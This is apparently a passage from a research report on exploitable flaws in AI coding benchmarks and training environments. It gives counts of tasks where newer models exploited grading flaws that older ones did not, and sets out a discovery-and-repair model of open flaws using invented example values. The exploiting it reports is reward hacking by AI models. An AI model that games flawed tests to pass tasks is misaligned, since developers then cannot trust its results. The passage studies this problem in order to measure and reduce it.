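New models can also exploit flaws that earlier models did not. Among the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both Claude Opus 4.7 and the newer Claude Fable 5 passed, Luo and colleagues found one that only Opus 4.7 had exploited and 25 that only Fable 5 had exploited. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the numbers were one and 70. Differences in access to the internet and to version history may explain some of the increase.

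Better technology therefore has a less certain effect on flaws in AI environments than on mispricings in markets. Cheaper trading lets investors use more capital to trade against a mispricing, which reduces it. A stronger AI model can help maintainers find flaws, but it can also exploit flaws they have missed.

### A model of open flaws

The model of software flaws earlier in the report used a single number for the share of flaws that each round removes. Splitting that number into discovery and repair shows why finding more flaws may not be enough:

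F(t+1) = F(t)(1 − d·r) + a

Here *F(t)* is the number of open flaws at the start of period *t*. In each period, maintainers discover a share *d* of them and properly repair a share *r* of those they discover, while *a* is the number of flaws that new tasks, faulty patches and other changes add. The number of open flaws settles at *a/(d·r)*, where repairs and additions balance.

The table uses invented values, with a = 10 and 50 open flaws at the start.

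| Case | d | r | Open flaws after five periods | Open flaws in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Discovery doubles | 0.8 | 0.5 | 27 | 25 |
| Discovery doubles but repair gets worse | 0.8 | 0.1 | 76 | 125 |

With the starting values, maintainers discover 20 flaws in each period and repair 10. If they have no time to repair more than 10, doubling discovery means they find 40 flaws but still repair 10, so r falls to 0.25 and the total stays at 50. For the total to rise to 125, the quality or number of repairs has to fall as well. That could happen if false reports take up the maintainers' time or if they rush their patches.

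Evidence on r varies widely. In Rajan's first repair experiments, none of the four methods properly repaired more than two of eight exploitable tasks using tests written by a language model. A later version checked each new test by running it, and produced working tests against 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a set of training data, or about 90%. r may be lower than that, because a test can block one wrong fix and leave the underlying flaw open.

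Discovery is also incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on 28 or 29 of Rajan's 49 tasks in each of three runs, but on 35 different tasks in the three runs combined, so each run missed at least six exploitable tasks. The closest figure for a is the share of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks affected by drift, 12 of 89, though drift does not usually create exploits. None of these audits measured d, r and a together for one environment.

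Several simplifications in the model could change the result. It assumes all flaws are equally easy to find, but maintainers probably find the obvious ones first, so d would fall over time. Every flaw also has the same weight, even though a flaw in shared grading code can affect hundreds of tasks. Known but unrepaired flaws count the same as hidden ones, although AI models may copy a known exploit. Finally, a is constant, whereas in practice more patches could introduce more flaws.

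The model also does not include how many of the open flaws an AI system in training can find. If the system finds the same share as the maintainers, then with the starting values it can find 40% of 50 flaws, or 20. If better AI doubles that share for both, the total eventually falls to 25, but the system can find 80% of them, which is again 20. In the long run the number it can find is a/r, so under this assumption only better repair or fewer new flaws would reduce it.
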